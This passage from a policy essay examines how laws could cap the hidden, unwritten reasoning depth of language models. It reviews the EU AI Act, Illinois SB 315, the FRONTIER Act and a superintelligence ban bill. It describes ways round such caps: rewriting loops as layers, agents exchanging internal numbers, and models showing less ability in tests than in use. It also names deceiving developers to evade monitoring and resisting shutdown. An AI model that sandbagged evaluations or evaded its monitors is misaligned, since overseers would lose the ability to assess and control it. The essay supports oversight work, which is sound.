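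A cap on effect would cover both gaps, because it would limit what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, however it does so. Redwood Research suggests one way to measure this. Testers would score models with and without written reasoning and learn how much one score usually rises with the other. Suppose that past models gained 5 points without written reasoning for every 10 they gained overall. If a new design gained 10 points overall and 12 without written reasoning, the testers would know, without having to know whether it had loops, that something in its architecture or training had disproportionately increased hidden reasoning.

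A model can get round a cap on effect by performing worse in the test than in use, the reverse of Volkswagen's cars, which performed better in emissions tests than on the road. This might happen because the developer tests half-heartedly or because the model doesn't show its full ability. Redwood Research therefore proposes that testers try progressively harder to bring out that ability, first with plain instructions, then with carefully chosen ones, and then with extra training.

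| Rule | Way round it | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on recurrence | Write the loop out as separate layers | Cap the total depth |
| Cap on depth | Do more in each layer, or let agents exchange internal numbers | Test unwritten ability, and limit what agents exchange |
| Cap on effect | Show less ability in the test than in use | Have outsiders run the tests, with extra training |

None of the repairs is complete. But to evade caps on both depth and effect, a developer would need a shallow design that performs poorly at unwritten reasoning in tests but well in use. Finding one is much harder than copying out a loop, so premise 5, that an architecture rule beats an outcome rule, may present a false choice, because regulators can use both.

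### Rules that act too late

Some campaigners would avoid technical definitions by banning any AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such a ban would fail as law, because regulation has to act before the harm occurs. If the harm defines the forbidden system, nobody can prove a violation until it is too late. The post points out that product safety and export laws already impose liability for creating a dangerous situation, regardless of intent, and that nuclear treaties succeeded by banning concrete precursors. It recommends equally precise thresholds for AI, arguing that companies would exploit vague ones.

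The lawyer's argument supports an architecture rule, since a company can calculate a model's depth before training. It is weaker against outcome rules in general, because it applies only to those that take effect after a disaster, and others rely on an early sign of one. Hubinger's proposal, for example, depends on whether a monitor catches sabotage in tests, which testers can find out before a company uses the model.

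Restricting a precursor also requires a demonstrated link to the harm. Highly enriched uranium has few uses other than weapons and certain reactors, but a network that uses 120 layers per token has many ordinary uses. There is still little evidence that it is more dangerous than one that uses 60.

A September 2026 bill to ban artificial superintelligence shows how difficult it is to define a ban by capability. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the House version as covering AI that surpasses people in most fields. A current chatbot might meet the first test but not the second.

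The bill also covers precursor abilities. Teknofilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno* lists several, including greatly speeding up AI research, resisting shutdown and using deception to evade human oversight. These are more specific than "could cause extinction", but somebody would still have to devise a test for each and decide what score is too high.

### What an inspector would need to see

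An inspector could check a lender's points score with a copy of the model and a list of where its inputs come from. To check a cap on depth in a frontier language model, the inspector would need much more:

- the program that defines the layers, including the largest number of loops it allows
- the training recipe, to confirm that the model's reasoning uses words with their ordinary meanings
- the software that runs the model, which sets the actual number of loops and controls what agents send to one another
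- records that tie all of this to the model people are using

The last item matters because a company could show an inspector one version and run another. A digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a file, would let the inspector compare the two. But the inspector would also have to check the running system, since a company can change the number of loops without changing the parameter file.

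Regulators would also need to calculate depth the same way for every company, because rewriting the calculation can lower a model's measured depth without changing the model. Redwood Research proposes that companies publish their method and apply it to models whose designs are public. Any shortcut that lowered a company's own figure would then lower the figures for the public models too.

Companies regard much of this information as their most valuable secret. Redwood Research's plan to rely on staff interviews and whistleblowers would avoid exposing it. The plan is more likely to work for architecture than for many other secrets, because many engineers need to know how a model works. If 50 people knew that a report was false, and each had an independent 5% chance of saying so, the chance that at least one would speak up would be 92%. With five people, it would be 23%.

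In practice, employees' chances of speaking up are unlikely to be independent, because those who see a colleague lose a job after raising concerns may all become more cautious. Interviews are also a poor way to establish an exact number, since an engineer may know that a model loops without knowing its opaque serial depth. Interviews would be better for confirming a simple statement, such as that no model runs its layers more than twice.

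The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, proposes a more direct compromise. It would give auditors access to a developer's unredacted documents, records, staff and systems. To protect trade secrets, the developer could require annual auditors to read the material on its premises and could restrict their notes and copies. It could also redact the published report, but would have to explain the redactions. Under these terms, an auditor could calculate a model's depth and publish only whether it exceeded a limit.

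### Models outside the usual reach of the law

Many laws apply when a company sells or releases a product, but a model can do harm before then, as the July attack on Hugging Face showed. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems offered to others and excludes incidents inside structured tests. The attack that prompted the bill began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

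An architecture rule would need to apply earlier still, when a company begins to train a prototype. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to this because it would cover development and internal use as well as release. However, it would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a company could experiment with a deeply looped prototype below that threshold. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed the threshold today, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The bill would allow officials to raise the threshold but not to lower it, so more efficient training could leave capable models uncovered.

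Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so inspectors can calculate its depth without asking permission, but they cannot stop users from altering it. A user can increase the depth by changing the program to run some layers several times, though an ordinary model may need further training to benefit. A regulator can forbid a bank or a hospital to use the altered model, but it has little chance of finding everyone who runs one privately.

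An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would cover modified versions of the named model unless the order provided otherwise. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so it would probably not bind a stranger who had downloaded the model months earlier.

On paper, the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois cover any developer whose models are accessible to users there, wherever the company is based, according to Crowell & Moring. A state could fine a Chinese company with American customers, but it could do much less to one that published its model and did no business in the United States.

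An international agreement could fill this gap, but architecture would be hard to verify across borders. A country can look for large data centres from their size and electricity demand, but the number of loops is a setting in a program, which satellites can't detect. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* concentrates on other measures, under which the United States would give China access to computer chips on equal terms and both countries would pace their most advanced AI, for instance by banning AI systems that build their own successors. A limit on depth could be part of such a deal only if each country let the other's inspectors into its AI companies.

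### Laws already in force

No law in force in the EU or Illinois limits the architecture of language models, but both jurisdictions give officials or auditors some of the information such a limit would require.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record each model's architecture and number of parameters and to give the record to the Commission's AI Office on request. Some open models are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers of the most capable models a way to show that they meet the Act's safety duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a model report that includes a general description of the architecture. The report may also have to describe changes such as a new architecture or a chain of thought that is harder for people to read. In *Astra appears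 to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) observes that under the code, the reports on monitorability that researchers appealed for in 2025 become a filing with a named recipient. Pachocki signed that appeal.

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model, and it can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could perhaps use these powers to make one company limit the loops in one model, if it found a serious risk that the limit would reduce, but it could not use them to ban looped models in general.

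Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law built on the same template, after California's and New York's, and says it adds a mandatory independent audit and stronger channels for whistleblowers. Large developers must publish a plan, called a framework, for managing catastrophic risks. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the framework must cover risks from models that a company uses only internally. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* explains that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and must see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law.

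This is management-based regulation, in which the company, not the state, chooses the safeguards. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that a large developer can be penalized for not following its own framework. Illinois could therefore indirectly enforce an architecture rule. If a company promised in its framework that no model would exceed twice the depth of a named open model, an auditor could check the promise and the state could punish a breach. But the company would be free to leave the promise out, and could presumably remove it in a later version.

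### Bills before Congress

The FRONTIER Act would create a similar national system. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. The largest developers would also need an assessment at least every six months from an organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce. The Act's definitions and reporting duties depend on computing power, money and risk, and do not restrict architecture.

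The bill does address hidden behaviour directly. A developer would have to report a model that deceived it to get round controls or monitoring, if this happened outside a test designed to provoke such deception and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The report would be due within 72 hours of the developer having good reason to believe that the deception had happened. This is an outcome rule, and its weakness is that a developer can report only the deception it notices. It will notice less if its models reason without writing their steps down.

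The emergency order is the closest the bill comes to a power to restrict architectures. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and could make the restriction depend on whether particular safeguards were in place. An order might stop a company from running a model with more than two loops until it could monitor the model properly. But the Secretary would have to show that the danger was imminent, and a gradual loss of monitorability would rarely meet that standard. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), this power would be the only way a federal authority could restrict a frontier model on those grounds.

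As introduced, the bill would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in several areas, including audits and incident reports. That could have made it harder for a state to require reports on depth. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two original sponsors, published an outline that would let more protective state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not released the full text.

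The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further, but it also doesn't restrict architecture. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on any advanced system, which the House version generally defines as one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The pause would last until a new federal department had staff and safety rules, and it would apply to ordinary and looped transformers above the threshold. The department could conceivably write rules about architecture, since advanced systems would need its approval before release after the pause. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

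The table gives the position at the start of December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Restricts architecture? | Most useful part for an architecture rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | In force, code voluntary | No | Architecture records and model reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | No | Audits against the company's own framework |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill under revision | No | Auditors' access, emergency orders |
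| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | In committee in both houses | No | Federal approval before release |

Both federal bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, but President Trump can still veto their bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan may advance a revised FRONTIER Act without her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

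Other politicians want to go beyond audits. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a planned bill from Representative Ro Khanna that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist. Congress is becoming more willing to regulate how companies develop AI, but so far it has focused on who or what develops a model and paid hardly any attention to the model's architecture.

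### Developers' objections and the replies

Developers object that an architecture rule would expose their designs. The audit provisions in Illinois and in the FRONTIER Act largely address this, because they let an auditor see secrets without publishing them. But if a regulator announced that a leading model had reached five times the depth of an open one, competitors would learn that extra depth was worth trying. Publishing only whether a model is above or below the limit would tell both competitors and the public less.

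A second complaint concerns competitiveness. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that replacing state AI laws with a single national standard would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions, and most of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate also has little bearing on architecture, since a single national rule could be strict or lenient. The cost of many different rules is a fair concern, which Illinois has partly addressed. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state can designate equivalent federal requirements, which a developer may then follow instead of the state's own.

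The published estimate that a developer without loops would need about 7% to 22% more computing power for training is a better guide for architecture itself. A company could absorb the extra expense, particularly if its rivals faced the same rule. The objection would become much stronger if full latent reasoning proved several times as efficient, since a national ban might then move the most capable models abroad. That possibility makes it more urgent to measure the advantage early, while developers would still lose little by giving it up.

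The objection best supported by past regulation is that a rule would lock in current techniques. A limit that seems sensible in 2026 could forbid a design that researchers later learn to monitor well, or permit one they later find dangerous. The classes of AI technology in TR 5469 avoid this problem because they change as verification improves. The FRONTIER Act similarly provides that auditors could lose their licences if new technology made their methods obsolete.

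A depth cap could work the same way. Congress could require regulators to review the cap every two years, let it expire unless they renewed it, and exempt any developer who showed that a deeper model was as easy to monitor as a permitted one. The exemption would make the cap a presumption that developers could rebut with evidence. It would also bring back the arguments over test results that the cap was meant to avoid, but only for companies that wanted to exceed it. Those companies would have to win the argument before using the model.
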